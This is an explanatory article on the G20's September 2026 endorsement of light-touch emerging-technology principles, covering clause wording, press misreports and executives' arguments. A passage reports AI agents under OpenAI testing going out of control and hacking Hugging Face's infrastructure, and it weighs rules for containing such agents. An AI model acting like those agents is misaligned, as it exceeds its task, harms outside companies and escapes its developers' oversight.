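# Reactions to the G20's September 2026 endorsement of light-touch AI rules

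## What the G20 ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies are 24 non-binding policy aims that ministers of the Group of 20 (G20) supported on 2 September 2026, at the end of a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The United States proposed them. In the most disputed part, governments aim to apply existing laws and regulators to new technologies, and to write new rules only where the existing ones leave a gap. Officials and journalists call this "light-touch" regulation, and most of them treated the Principles as a statement about artificial intelligence (AI) because that was the technology they were thinking about most.

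US officials and several technology executives praised the agreement. European and Canadian officials were more guarded, and a Chinese scholar and several civil-society and safety groups criticised it. Much of this argument depends on what the ministers agreed to, and some press accounts attribute things to the document that are not in it.

### The forum and the count of twenty

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Ministers and leaders negotiate joint statements by consensus, without a vote, and issue a statement once no government at the table still objects to it. The G20 cannot make law, so a government that later ignores a statement breaks no law, and the Principles have only persuasive force. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, a piece for the technology site The Next Web, argued that agreed G20 language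 still matters because national governments cite it when they act at home.

The United States holds the G20's rotating presidency in 2026. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the U.S. Department of Commerce hosted the Chapel Hill meeting. According to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the ministers reached consensus on both the Principles and a longer Innovation Ministerial Statement in six parts, or "pillars".

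Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the result was unanimous. "That means we had all 20 countries agree," he told reporters, as quoted in *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He added that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus to make a point, but this time they had kept to the topics under discussion.

The G20 has 21 members, only 19 of them countries, and the US government had decided months earlier not to invite South Africa to meetings during the American presidency. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) announced the decision in *America Welcomes a New G20* and said that Poland would join the meetings. One of Rubio's complaints was that South Africa, as the previous host, had ignored US objections to consensus statements. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said in New York in September that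 he was disappointed in the other members for not speaking up, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings*. Neither man mentioned Chapel Hill by name, but Rubio's announcement covered the whole year.

The ministers were more careful in their wording than Lutnick. Both documents open with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and neither lists the governments. The British government used similar wording when it published the G20 (2026) statement on its website two days later, attributing it to the ministers "who met in North Carolina". The unanimity was therefore among the governments that attended, which was still notable because they included China and Russia.

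### Three parts, and no mention of AI

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) consists of a preamble and three lists, each beginning "We aim to". The lists follow a technology from the laboratory to everyday use.

Part I, on research, has seven aims. Ministers want to fund foundational research in ways that attract private money, mix public, private and venture capital, and cut the paperwork for government grants. They also want stronger routes from publicly funded research to the market. Another aim is to share intermediate results from abandoned projects, where privacy and intellectual-property law allows, so that others can learn from them.

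Part II has eight aims for turning working prototypes into products on sale. The ministers favour regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator suspends some rules so that a firm can test something new, on the condition of "appropriate risk management". They also favour quicker permits for pilot projects, reasoning that a supervised setting carries less risk, and want governments to be early customers. Aim II.4 says that what regulators learn in sandboxes should inform "the revision or development" of regulations, so the ministers expect some new regulation even in the commercial part of the document.

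Part III, on adoption, has nine aims. The first six have caused most of the controversy. The other three cover infrastructure, digital skills and voluntary international cooperation.

The Principles refer to "emerging technologies" throughout and never mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The omission was deliberate on the American side. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, told the delegates that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", and singling out AI would have done that. The aims still cover AI, along with other emerging technologies such as drones.

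The other document, the G20's Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), refers to AI by name. Its first pillar summarizes the Principles, and the others cover AI in public services, technical training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. In the second pillar, ministers "acknowledge" the G20's 2019 AI Principles. In the fifth, they affirm that consumers will decide through market competition which AI models suit them best, in wording that sounds distinctly American. But in the opening paragraph ministers also support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to deployment, and the first pillar includes protecting people from risks among the purposes of policy.

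### The clauses on regulation

In III.1 the G20 ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, "where appropriate". A medical regulator, for example, would handle diagnostic software, and a financial supervisor would handle a bank's lending model. The ministers reason that these regulators know their field, already have enforcement tools, and understand the risks in context. This is sensible for AI at its point of use, but it is less clear which existing regulator would oversee a general-purpose model that a company is still training and that belongs to no sector yet. The ministers attached no test to "where appropriate", so each government decides for itself.

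III.2 is the clause closest to a limit on new law. Ministers aim to "focus" new regulation on novel problems that current law "cannot adequately address", and to design new rules to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. A government that wants an AI law can satisfy this by arguing that the problem is new and that current law handles it badly, and no one else judges whether the argument is good. Kratsios gave an example that meets this standard in remarks reported by IANS. He said commercial drone delivery needed new rules because existing aviation rules were not written with fleets of delivery drones in mind.

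The Ministerial Statement omits the word "adequately" from its summary, in which ministers would focus new regulation on novel considerations that existing frameworks "cannot address". Read literally, that sets a higher bar for new regulation, since a law can address a problem poorly. The omission is probably an accident of shortening the text, but anyone quoting the agreement in a national debate could still pick the version that suits them.

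III.3 and III.5 can conflict, and the ministers did not say which should prevail. Under III.3, governments should rely on existing law where they can and let regulators choose a route where that law fits poorly. Once set, the route should stay "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable for those relying on it". Under III.5, governments should review and update their rules where new technical capabilities or operating evidence show that current requirements no longer suit the technology. If a system does something unexpected, a regulator will cite III.5 to justify changing the requirements, while a company that has built its compliance around the approved route will cite III.3 to oppose the change.

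In III.5, ministers referred to requirements that are no longer "appropriately calibrated", which can justify tightening a rule as readily as loosening it. They also tied the review to "deployed technologies", so a dangerous capability found in a developer's internal tests before release would not clearly trigger it.

In III.6, the ministers said governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they weigh up a regulatory approach. If a safety review holds back a useful medical tool for a year, for example, the harm to patients who went without it should be counted. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which regulators sometimes neglect. But the clause is lopsided, because the ministers named the harm of adopting too late and left the harm of adopting too early to "other factors". They did add that adoption should be trustworthy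 and secure as well as timely.

Each of these aims has some such qualification, and "where appropriate" alone occurs four times in the Principles. These qualifications allowed governments with detailed AI statutes, such as the European Union with its AI Act, to support the same text as governments with hardly any AI law, but they also limit what anyone can prove by citing it.

In the preamble, the ministers also call on G20 members to make their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in how they govern such technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". They repeat this sentence word for word in the Ministerial Statement. It can protect a country that wants strict rules as well as one that wants none. It gives international governance only weak support, since it merely allows for discussions. In III.9, however, the ministers promote voluntary international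 cooperation and the sharing of best practice.

### The clause that is not there

The best-known claim about the Chapel Hill agreement is that G20 members promised not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The claim began as a description of what US officials wanted. Just before the meeting opened, Rozen (2026) quoted a White House official in Reuters as saying that the United States would press member countries "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development". Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) repeated the line the next day.

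*US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reported that the Principles call on G20 nations to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Two days after the meeting, TechRepublic made the claim in a headline, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

Neither the Principles nor the Ministerial Statement contains such a clause. Nor does the G20's AI Prosperity Objectives (2026), a third document from the same day, which consists of nine aims on AI skills and training. The word "oversight" does not appear in any of the three. The Commerce Department's own PDF of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* has the same wording as the copy in the University of Toronto's G20 archive, so a difference between versions does not explain the absence.

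Bloomberg's summary was otherwise accurate, including on sector-specific rules and the downsides of delay. The extra clause may have come from an earlier draft, though none seems to be public, or reporters may have repeated the White House official's line. The timing makes the second explanation plausible for at least some of the coverage. In a second Reuters report on 1 September, Rozen and Whittington noted that Kratsios told journalists China had signed the Principles but gave them no copy, so the first day's stories relied on his speech and on briefings.

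Or the reporters may have been drawing an inference, since governments that use existing regulators where appropriate and write new rules only for gaps will have less need of a new AI agency. But III.1 is about which frameworks to apply and III.2 is about the scope of rules, so a government could follow both and still set up a new body to fill a gap left by existing regulators. An official could cite the Principles to argue that a proposed AI regulator would duplicate existing protections, but not to claim that the G20 agreed not to have one.

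A flat promise would also have been awkward for the host. Axios reported from Chapel Hill that the Trump administration was still debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told the ministers by video that he opposed creating a new regulator.

Kratsios was much milder on the record than the anonymous official. In his opening speech he told ministers that adopting the Principles did not mean harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulatory institutions, according to Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, a report for Turkey's Anadolu news agency. That fits the sovereignty sentence well. He also said that a G20 working group had finalised the Principles within a few months. If the text was already final when the meeting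 opened, any pressure US officials applied that week over oversight bodies is unlikely to have been about its wording. They may have been pressing governments directly, or bargaining over the Ministerial Statement, which does not mention such bodies either.

Kratsios's summaries were still a little firmer than the document. His prepared remarks, which Rozen had seen, said countries had agreed to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", where the ministers wrote "focus" in III.2. Reserving regulation for novel problems rules it out for all others, while focusing it on them makes them a priority. Rozen and Whittington went further when they paraphrased his speech, writing that countries had agreed to avoid entirely new regulations for AI, which no minister had agreed to do.

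TechRepublic made a different addition, reporting that the Principles favour "rules focused on demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks". The ministers drew no such distinction. The phrase closely resembles advice that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave at the meeting, and the article quotes him a few lines later. The error matters because allowing governments to act only on demonstrated harm would exclude most precautionary regulation of advanced AI, which is meant to address harms that have not happened yet. The ministers' text does not rule out such regulation. III.1 refers to the "contextual understanding of risks", and III.4, on technical standards, refers to a balance of risks and opportunities.

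### Ministers' support, leaders' adoption

The ministers said they "support" the Principles, though several reports said the G20 had "adopted" them. The Star began its story by saying that countries had agreed "to adopt" the Principles, but noted later in it that they were to go to the G20's heads of state and government for formal adoption in December. The leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the US invitation list again leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). As of 6 December the leaders had not met. They could adopt the Principles as they stand, change them, or leave them as a ministers' text.

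## How US officials and technology executives defended the principles

American officials and the executives they invited to Chapel Hill made several separate arguments for light-touch regulation. A government could accept Kratsios's argument about policy design but reject Huang's about harm. Some speakers defended positions that went well beyond anything the ministers supported.

### Old questions about new technologies

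Kratsios told the delegates that they did not need to "approach each innovation in isolation", Rozen and Whittington reported. The G20 ministers reasoned in their preamble that technologies differ, but governments keep facing the same questions about them, such as how to attract investment, keep rules predictable while leaving room for innovation, and earn public trust. A government that works out good answers can therefore reuse them when the next technology appears.

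This argument works well for much of AI. A lender that discriminates harms the applicant the same way whether a clerk or a model made the decision, so a separate AI statute might only add a second set of paperwork.

This argument is weaker as a case for light rules in particular. The ministers advise governments to learn from how mature technologies developed under earlier policies. Medicines and aircraft are mature technologies, and governments earned public trust in them partly by requiring approval before sale. Kratsios therefore needs a further reason to think that AI should be treated like technologies that developed under permissive rules.

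After the endorsement, supporters mostly talked about growth. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said that flexible policy frameworks "will drive economic growth and prosperity", and Lutnick said that the ministers' statement gave entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas". In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), Neil Bradley, chief policy officer of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the hosts for building consensus and called for "sensible regulatory frameworks". Bradley did not name the Principles or any of their aims, so his statement is weak evidence of which rules American business wants.

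### Sacks and Musk on asking permission

Sacks told the ministers that the United States would "really oppose" an "FDA for AI", according to IANS's *US rejects FDA for AI at G20* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration has a similar role for aircraft. Sacks argued for treating AI differently because approval in those fields can take years, while AI companies release new models every two months.

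He expected any agency that approved AI releases to become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He also attributed Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation". He doubted that the founders of Google and Meta, who were young and started in modest settings, could have got their products through an approval process in Washington.

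Sacks said that the law already deals with fraud, discrimination, defective products, non-consensual imagery and breaches of privacy and copyright, and that governments could consider additional disclosure rules and audits for AI. He would also let them regulate products that have succeeded and whose effects they understand better. A government could probably require large developers to publish audited safety reports without contradicting his position.

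A government can review models without copying the FDA's timetable, though he is right that a review lasting years would be useless for models that companies replace within months. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has a voluntary framework that may give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A fixed delay also does not add up from one model to the next. If every model waits 30 days and reviews can overlap, a company that finishes a model every two months still releases one every two months, each 30 days late.

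In June, Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By his figures, a mandatory 30-day review would cause a one-time loss of between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. That loss matters, but it would keep growing only if the agency fell behind and the queue lengthened, so the DMV comparison is the more serious part of his case.

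The point about young founders applies to a system that covers everyone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body that would not expect start-ups or universities to submit their less advanced models, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. But that boundary is hard to draw. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains part of the difficulty. A company triggers the FDA's authority when it markets a drug, but AI has no equally clear trigger. If building a system for internal use is enough, a retailer such as Walmart might count as an AI company.

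Sacks's list of existing laws is also less reassuring on copyright. He said copyright law applies to AI, but the administration he advises filed a brief supporting OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. The brief argued that such training is fair use. Lutnick argued at the same meeting for letting AI companies train on copyrighted works, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*.

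When Kratsios asked what foreign governments should do, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, argued more broadly that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal". He added that in the European Union they are "generally default illegal". Axios and the news agency AFP, in a story carried by the Jamaica Observer (2026), reported the remarks.

If a product is legal by default, the company can sell it until someone shows that it is harmful, and the public bears any harm in the meantime. If it is illegal by default, the public goes without any benefit until the company shows that it is safe. Most people accept the permissive default for a new phone app and the strict one for a new vaccine, because a mistake with a vaccine could be much worse and harder to undo. Musk gave the ministers no way to tell which AI systems are more like apps and which are more like vaccines.

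He also exaggerated about Europe. The EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices and attaches conditions to others, but most AI systems need no official permission. Musk conceded that European regulation slows new technology but "doesn't ultimately stop" it. The G20 ministers recommended exemptions from "select regulatory provisions" in supervised trials rather than choosing a general default. Those exemptions would be pointless if the provisions did not otherwise apply.

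### Huang's actual-harm rule

Huang came closest to offering a general test for when to regulate, though the G20 ministers did not adopt it. He advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", according to The Star. He added that the technology was still "in its formative stages" and that every company had to take responsibility for developing AI safely. On this view, governments would act only on harm that had already happened and leave prevention to companies.

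The rule has advantages. People can imagine far more harms than will occur, and a law against a harm that never occurs still makes companies pay to comply and delays or prevents some useful products. Legislators who act before the first case also have to guess how the harm will happen. If they guess wrong, companies have to comply with a law that doesn't protect the public. After a real case, investigators can find out what failed.

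It is less clear what counts as "actual" harm. A patient who goes untreated because of faulty diagnostic software has clearly suffered it. If a developer finds in testing that its model could help someone make a weapon, there is evidence of danger but no victim. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* describes a US House bill that would require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents within seven days. Breaches and incidents have already happened, while a dangerous capability is only a potential for harm. Huang's rule is close to ordinary risk regulation if he would let governments act on test results and near misses. Otherwise, governments would have to ignore some of the best evidence available before an accident.

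The larger problem is that Huang's rule is the same however bad the first harm might be. Suppose a safety rule costs *C* a year and would fully prevent a harm of size *L*, which otherwise has probability *p* of happening in any given year. A government that waits for the first case will wait 1/*p* years on average. It saves about *C*/*p* in compliance costs, suffers the loss *L*, and then regulates anyway. Waiting is cheaper only if *C*/*p* is larger than *L*, or equivalently, if *C* is larger than *pL*.

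As a hypothetical example, if the rule costs $1 billion a year and the harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the break-even loss is $100 billion. Huang's advice is correct for smaller losses, even though the harm is quite possible. It is wrong for larger ones, and if a society cannot recover from the loss, it cannot apply the lesson afterwards. Nobody knows the probability precisely, which is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster but does not justify treating the probability as zero, as Huang's advice in effect does until the first case.

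Huang did not apply the same standard to his own warnings. He told the ministers that failing to take advantage of AI and being "left behind" was "the single worst outcome", as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. Many of them nodded, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Being left behind is also a hypothetical harm, yet Huang wanted governments to respond to it by adopting AI faster and building data centres. He could reply that his rule covers only restrictions, and that restrictions need a stronger justification than encouragement does. But governments that consider the predicted harms of delay, as III.6 recommends, should also consider those of moving too fast.

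His evidence that light regulation brings investment was weak. He said Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure this year, and credited US regulation and energy policy. Sacks told the same meeting that total investment in AI infrastructure this year was about $800 billion, so the two men must have been counting different things. Neither figure shows how much less companies would have invested under stricter rules.

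The US government has not followed Huang's rule either, since it has acted on what users might do. In June it restricted access to powerful models from the AI developer Anthropic over concerns that users could get around the models' safety controls. Anthropic complied but argued that the weakness did not justify such a broad recall, according to PYMNTS.

### The break-ins during testing

Huang spoke soon after an incident that fits his rule unusually well. During an OpenAI test, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) went out of control and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios (2026) called it a "shocking breach", and Rozen and Whittington reported that it had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bloomberg's story in The Star referred to a "recent spate of attacks by rogue AI models".

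A break-in at a real company is actual harm in any ordinary sense, even if the intruder steals nothing, because the victim has to find out what happened and repair its systems. So Huang's condition for regulating had already been met when he spoke. Under his rule, governments could require developers to contain their agents during tests and to report any that escape. If a computer intrusion is too minor to count, the rule needs a threshold for harm, which Huang did not give.

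It is harder to say how much regulation the incident would justify. Under a narrow reading, regulators could write rules to stop agents under test from hacking other companies. Under a wider one, they could write rules for any agent that pursues its task in ways the developer did not intend, including one that might some day break into a hospital. The wider reading can be reasonable even if no hospital has been harmed, because the same failure could lead to either kind of break-in. But a company could call the hospital case hypothetical. Every future harm differs in some way from the last one, and regulators cannot use Huang's distinction to decide which differences matter.

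Before the first break-in, a containment requirement would have been a rule against a hypothetical harm, and Huang would have advised leaving it out. Waiting may have worked tolerably well here, if the damage was modest and developers and governments learn from it. That would be partly luck, because the agents' capabilities and what they happened to reach limited the damage. More capable agents could do much more in a first incident.

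The break-in also counts against the other half of Huang's advice, that companies should look after safety themselves. OpenAI was responsible for its own test, but another company suffered the intrusion. A developer that pays for only part of the damage it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Product-liability law, which Sacks would rely on, can help by making the developer pay, but only up to what the developer is worth.

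The incident is weak support for an "FDA for AI", however, because the agents were still in testing. A regulator that examined only finished products before sale would have acted too late. Rules for testing would have been more useful.

### Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more cautious than Huang, mainly because of the speed of AI progress rather than the break-in. He told Axios that he would not treat Hugging Face as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto". He worried that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities while "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected the pace of OpenAI's releases from then on to depend on progress in safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

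At the ministerial, Altman said, "Worry is warranted. Worry is how we anticipate problems." Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* contrasted this with Huang's remark, and the two are hard to reconcile because anticipating problems means acting on harms that are still hypothetical. But Altman was not asking the ministers for strict laws. He called the use of AI "non-negotiable", and Gizmodo quoted him as wanting "sufficient constraints on our system to avoid catastrophic risks" while respecting each country's sovereignty, which sounds like a reference to OpenAI's own constraints.

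He told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. He called the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, a "productive process". He also said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he first testified there in 2023, but it had not done so.

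OpenAI had already looked for an international arrangement outside the G20. At the June summit of the G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies, company executive Chris Lehane described growing support for a forum where "the different democratic countries" could try to agree on standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. The summit ended without a framework, and Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* noted US opposition to multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage. A forum of democracies would also exclude China, whose government took part in Chapel Hill.

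Hassabis went further than Altman. He called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems and told them they had to grasp the opportunity "in a responsible way", Rozen and Whittington reported. In July, he had published a detailed plan for an American-led standards body with a mostly independent board. Developers would share frontier models with the body 30 days before release. It would test the models for security, biological and other threats, and check how well their safeguards resist attempts to evade them. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed, ITPro reported.

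That last stage is prior approval, which Sacks told the ministers to avoid, though it covers far fewer products and takes much less time than the FDA's process. It also breaks Huang's rule, because a test for biological threats is meant to catch a danger before it harms anyone. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis thought the government's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June showed the need for something steadier than ad hoc directives. This is a strong reply to Sacks, because a government without a regular procedure can still block a model when it becomes alarmed, and companies then face delays they can't predict.

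Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the ministers that countries should not restrict open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Hassabis's plan would cover frontier models "whether they are open or closed", so once the tests became compulsory, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release the weights in the United States.

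The June restrictions give Zuckerberg a good argument. They cut off users in allied as well as rival countries, and a country that runs a downloaded model does not depend on Washington for continued access. But open weights make it much riskier to wait for harm before acting. A company can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own servers, but no one can recall every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release matters more for open models because there may be little a regulator can do afterwards.

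All these executives had money at stake. Rozen and Whittington pointed out that government requirements that slow down new models could reduce AI companies' profits, and that the companies want either less regulation or a hand in writing it. Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026) that his job included making "the American technology stack" successful around the world. These interests don't settle whether the arguments are right, and commercial interest does not always favour fewer rules. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say that the regulation these companies support could hold back smaller competitors. The executives' advice on data centres also matched their businesses. Huang, who sells the chips, said that every country needed to build its own infrastructure, while Altman, who sells access to models, said that countries could rent capacity abroad.

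## The argument that flexible governance could become the most rigid choice

Sacks's advice to regulate AI products later, once they have succeeded, assumes that governments will still be able to change course then. *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), published by the small newsletter Moveable Feed the day after the endorsement, argued that they might not, under the subtitle "Why 'flexible governance' may be the most rigid choice of all".

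This was a single post in a small newsletter, so it is poor evidence of what anyone else thought. The writer says the left sees industry capture, the right sees an advantage in the race with China and the centre sees a pragmatic first step, but names nobody who holds any of these views. The post also quotes none of the 24 aims. The argument still deserves attention because it could be correct even if the ministers left every government free to pass whatever laws it likes.

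### The argument step by step

With one unstated step filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The G20 ministers endorsed mild, adjustable rules, so AI companies can expect few new constraints.
2. Mild rules suit large general-purpose models sold through cloud platforms, and the companies that already own them, because those companies gain most from the freedom to grow.
3. Governments that see a choice between heavy and light regulation ask how to manage the risks of such models. They stop asking whether other kinds of AI deserve support.
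4. Governments could use regulation to favour other kinds, such as narrower systems whose behaviour people can verify. Under flexible governance they pass up the chance.
5. (Unstated.) The longer companies, customers and regulators build on one kind of AI, the more it costs them to change to another.
6. Therefore, flexible governance may fix the direction of AI for the next decade more firmly than stricter rules would.

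The argument is mainly about which AI gets built. The writer expects governments to keep regulating, but always in reaction to what companies have already done. The writer does not say that the ministers prohibited later regulation. New York City's mayor had just announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade. The writer calls such measures "pressure valves" because a city can keep a product out of its classrooms for a year without changing what the industry builds next.

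Premise 2 is open to dispute because light rules also help small challengers. A company needs lawyers, auditors and test engineers to comply with a strict law, and a large company can spread that cost over far more sales than a small one can. Which effect is larger depends on the rule, and the writer does not discuss this.

The comparison in the conclusion is weaker still, because companies adapt to detailed rules too. A developer that has spent three years getting its model certified has a reason to defend the certification scheme, and so do the auditors it pays. If arrangements become hard to change because people adapt to them, strict rules can too, and repealing them takes a legislative vote. The argument could show that flexible governance is more rigid than it looks, but not that it is the most rigid choice.

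### Why an early lead is hard to reverse

Political scientists have studied the unstated fifth step at length. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, used the term "path dependence" only for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. This happens under increasing returns, meaning that as more people use one option, its benefits grow relative to the alternatives and leaving it becomes harder.

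Pierson illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, but it settles over time and depends largely on the early draws. The expected final share of red always equals the current share. A red first draw leaves two red balls out of three, which raises the expected share from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, adding a red ball raises it only to 50.5 per cent.

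The timing of the Chapel Hill endorsement is a problem for the newsletter's argument, because the endorsement came late in the development of the technology. Companies had already spent years and enormous sums building large general-purpose models before any minister supported the Principles. If that kind of AI has a self-reinforcing lead, the G20 added very little to it. The endorsement came earlier in the development of international AI rules, so it could matter more there, though the G20 already had its 2019 AI Principles.

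Pierson took from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and general-purpose AI meets all of them to some degree:

- Set-up costs are high. A developer has to pay for training a large model before the first customer pays for using it.
- People learn by doing, so engineers who have built one such model build the next one better.
- Users benefit when others choose the same option. Software firms write tools for the models that most customers have, and those tools attract more customers.
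- Expectations can fulfil themselves, because investors back the approach that they expect other investors to back.

But these conditions don't tie customers to a particular product. Developers replace their models every few months, and a data centre can train and run narrow systems as well as general ones. Any lock-in would be to a general approach, which is harder to detect than dependence on one supplier.

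The economists Liebowitz and Margolis raised a standard objection, which Pierson discussed at length. If a neglected technology is better in the long run, someone can get rich by investing in it now, so markets should rarely stay on an inferior path for long. Critics have also denied that better technologies lost in the most famous supposed cases, such as the QWERTY keyboard. A supporter of the Principles could similarly argue that general-purpose AI models may dominate because they are more useful.

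Pierson thought the objection had considerable merit, but only where investors can collect the long-run benefits. This limit matters for the newsletter's example of verifiable systems. When such a system fails, courts, regulators and rival developers can all find out why, and the original developer cannot charge them for the lesson, so even patient investors will put too little money into verifiability. Pierson also argued that mistakes last longer in politics than in markets because political institutions face less competition, politicians have short time horizons, and most decision rules favour the status quo.

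Two of Pierson's political mechanisms support premises 2 and 3. People who gain power under a set of rules can use it to change the rules further in their favour, so small differences in power grow. And because politics is confusing, people fit new information into their existing "mental maps" and tend to discard what doesn't fit. A ministry that judges its AI policy by adoption rates will collect figures on adoption and hire people who know how to raise it. After some years, hardly anyone there may know enough to propose a different kind of AI. The newsletter's writer seems to mean this by calling flexible governance a "binding constraint on imagination".

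Twenty years before Pierson, Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, attributes much of the later difficulty to groups that have grown up around a technology and want it to continue.

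Both sides can use this dilemma. Huang's advice to wait for actual harm relies on the first half, that governments know too little early on. A Moveable Feed's warning relies on the second, that a technology is hard to change once it has spread. Collingridge wanted people to keep a technology easy to change even after that point. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

The ministers asked mostly for adaptable rules rather than adaptable technology. A government can have rules that are easy to amend while the technology they cover gets harder to change every year. The ministers came closest to asking for adaptable technology in III.7, where they support "interoperable" infrastructure, which could make it easier to replace one system with another.

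### How a non-binding agreement hardens

Lawyers call agreements like the Principles soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses a scale devised by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. On this scale, an agreement is harder if its rules are more precise, if they bind governments more strictly, and if governments delegate more authority to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. The Principles are very soft by all three measures because their aims are hedged and they have no outside judge.

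An agreement can therefore harden in one respect at a time. In the usual account, governments first agree on loose norms, grow used to them, and later write them into binding law. Shaffer and Pollack accepted that this happens, mostly when powerful states agree. When powerful states disagree and each stands to lose from the other's preferred rules, a government may promote soft law to weaken a binding law it dislikes. Their main example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. In such conflicts, negotiations over soft law turn into hard bargaining, and the binding law becomes less certain.

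AI looks more like this second case, since the European Union already has a binding AI law and the American government dislikes it. An American trade official could cite III.2 to argue that part of the EU AI Act duplicates existing protections. This would not win a lawsuit, but European officials would have to answer an argument based on a text their own side had supported.

Just before the endorsement, Stan argued that an agreed sentence is harder to change than a summit speech. A speech commits only the speaker, while a minister who wants to change agreed G20 wording needs every other government to accept the change. Stan was referring to a sentence against new oversight bodies, which was left out of the Principles, but the reasoning also applies to the sentences that were included.

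Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, stressed by contrast that states can renounce and revise soft law more easily than treaties. Both points can hold, because a government needs everyone's consent to rewrite the Principles but can ignore them without asking anyone. How rigid they become will depend on whether governments find it useful to keep citing them.

### What the ministers' clauses imply

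III.3, on keeping an established regulatory pathway stable, best supports the newsletter's argument. Companies will hire and invest based on the pathway, and each investment makes a later change more expensive. Pierson described this process, and here the ministers want it to happen. They have a good reason, because few companies would develop hospital software under rules that might change next month. But governments give up some flexibility in exchange for investment.

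III.6, on the losses from delayed or forgone adoption, supports the argument less than it first seems to. Those losses may grow as AI spreads, but the harm from a bad system also grows with the number of users, so a government could still have good reason to restrict a system that everyone uses.

Suppose a system gives each user *b* more benefit than the best replacement would, and does *h* more harm per user. Each user loses *s* by switching. With *N* users, replacing the system is worthwhile if *Nh* is larger than *N*(*b* + *s*), which reduces to *h* being larger than *b* + *s* regardless of the number of users.

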